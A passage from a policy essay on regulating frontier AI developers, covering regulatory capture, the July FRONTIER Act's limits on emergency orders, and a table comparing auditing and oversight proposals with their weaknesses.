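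The enforcement game partly addresses the concern that giving a regulator power to punish makes it a target for capture. If evading a rule is worth $100 million to a developer and the regulator cannot punish evasion, the developer keeps the $100 million without lobbying anybody. If the regulator can punish evasion, the developer has to spend money on influencing it and may fail. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* similarly argues, in discussing self-regulatory bodies, that capture threatens every arrangement, including the present one, in which developers already exert great influence through lobbying that the public cannot see.

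This works well when the concern is weak rules, because a captured regulator is then little worse than none. It works less well when the concern is barriers to entry, since a powerless agency cannot exclude anyone. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of such barriers by exempting smaller companies, as the July FRONTIER Act does for its heaviest duties, and by keeping decisions about competition away from the safety regulator.

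Political misuse is already possible without a new law, as the use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 showed. A statute could make such misuse harder. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk before issuing a final order, which would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

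An administration determined to punish a company could still give a different reason, such as national security. Such limits also slow down a regulator acting in good faith. But they would be a clear improvement on informal negotiations over export controls and would leave a written record that courts, Congress and rival developers could examine.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Weakness it targets | Evidence | New weakness |
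|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors and pooled fees | Developers choose and pay auditors | Strong for the whole package in Gujarat; untested in AI | Too few auditors; lobbying over who gets assigned |
| Mandatory rotation | Auditors want to keep the client | Mixed | Loss of knowledge about the developer |
| Ban on selling other services | Auditors hope for other work | Fairly good in accounting | Fewer organisations willing to audit |
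| Audit oversight board | Nobody checks the auditors | Good in accounting, where standards exist | Auditors and developers may write the board's standards |
| Regulatory markets and licensed verifiers | Government lacks expertise | Theory; garages suggest a risk of leniency | Competition to be lenient |
| Certificates with legal protection | Developers have little reason to accept outside checks | None from AI | Victims lose a way to sue |
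| Self-regulatory body | Low public pay and slow rules | Mixed record in finance | A few developers fund and may dominate it |
| Industry levy and higher pay | Small public budgets | Faster drug reviews, with disputed effects on safety | Dependence on a few payers |
| Legal access rights | Developers can refuse tests | Common in other audit systems; new in the EU | Leaks, and misuse by government |
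| Resident inspectors | Officials see only what developers prepare | Long use in nuclear power and banking | Inspectors may identify with the company |
| Cooling-off periods | Officials hope for jobs with developers | Mixed findings on the revolving door | Harder recruitment |
| Agency covering several industries | One industry dominates its regulator | Weak; trucking is a counterexample | Less specialist knowledge |
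| Approval before release | A regulator's ignorance favours the developer | Aircraft certification, which failed when the regulator delegated too much | Barriers to entry; political favouritism |
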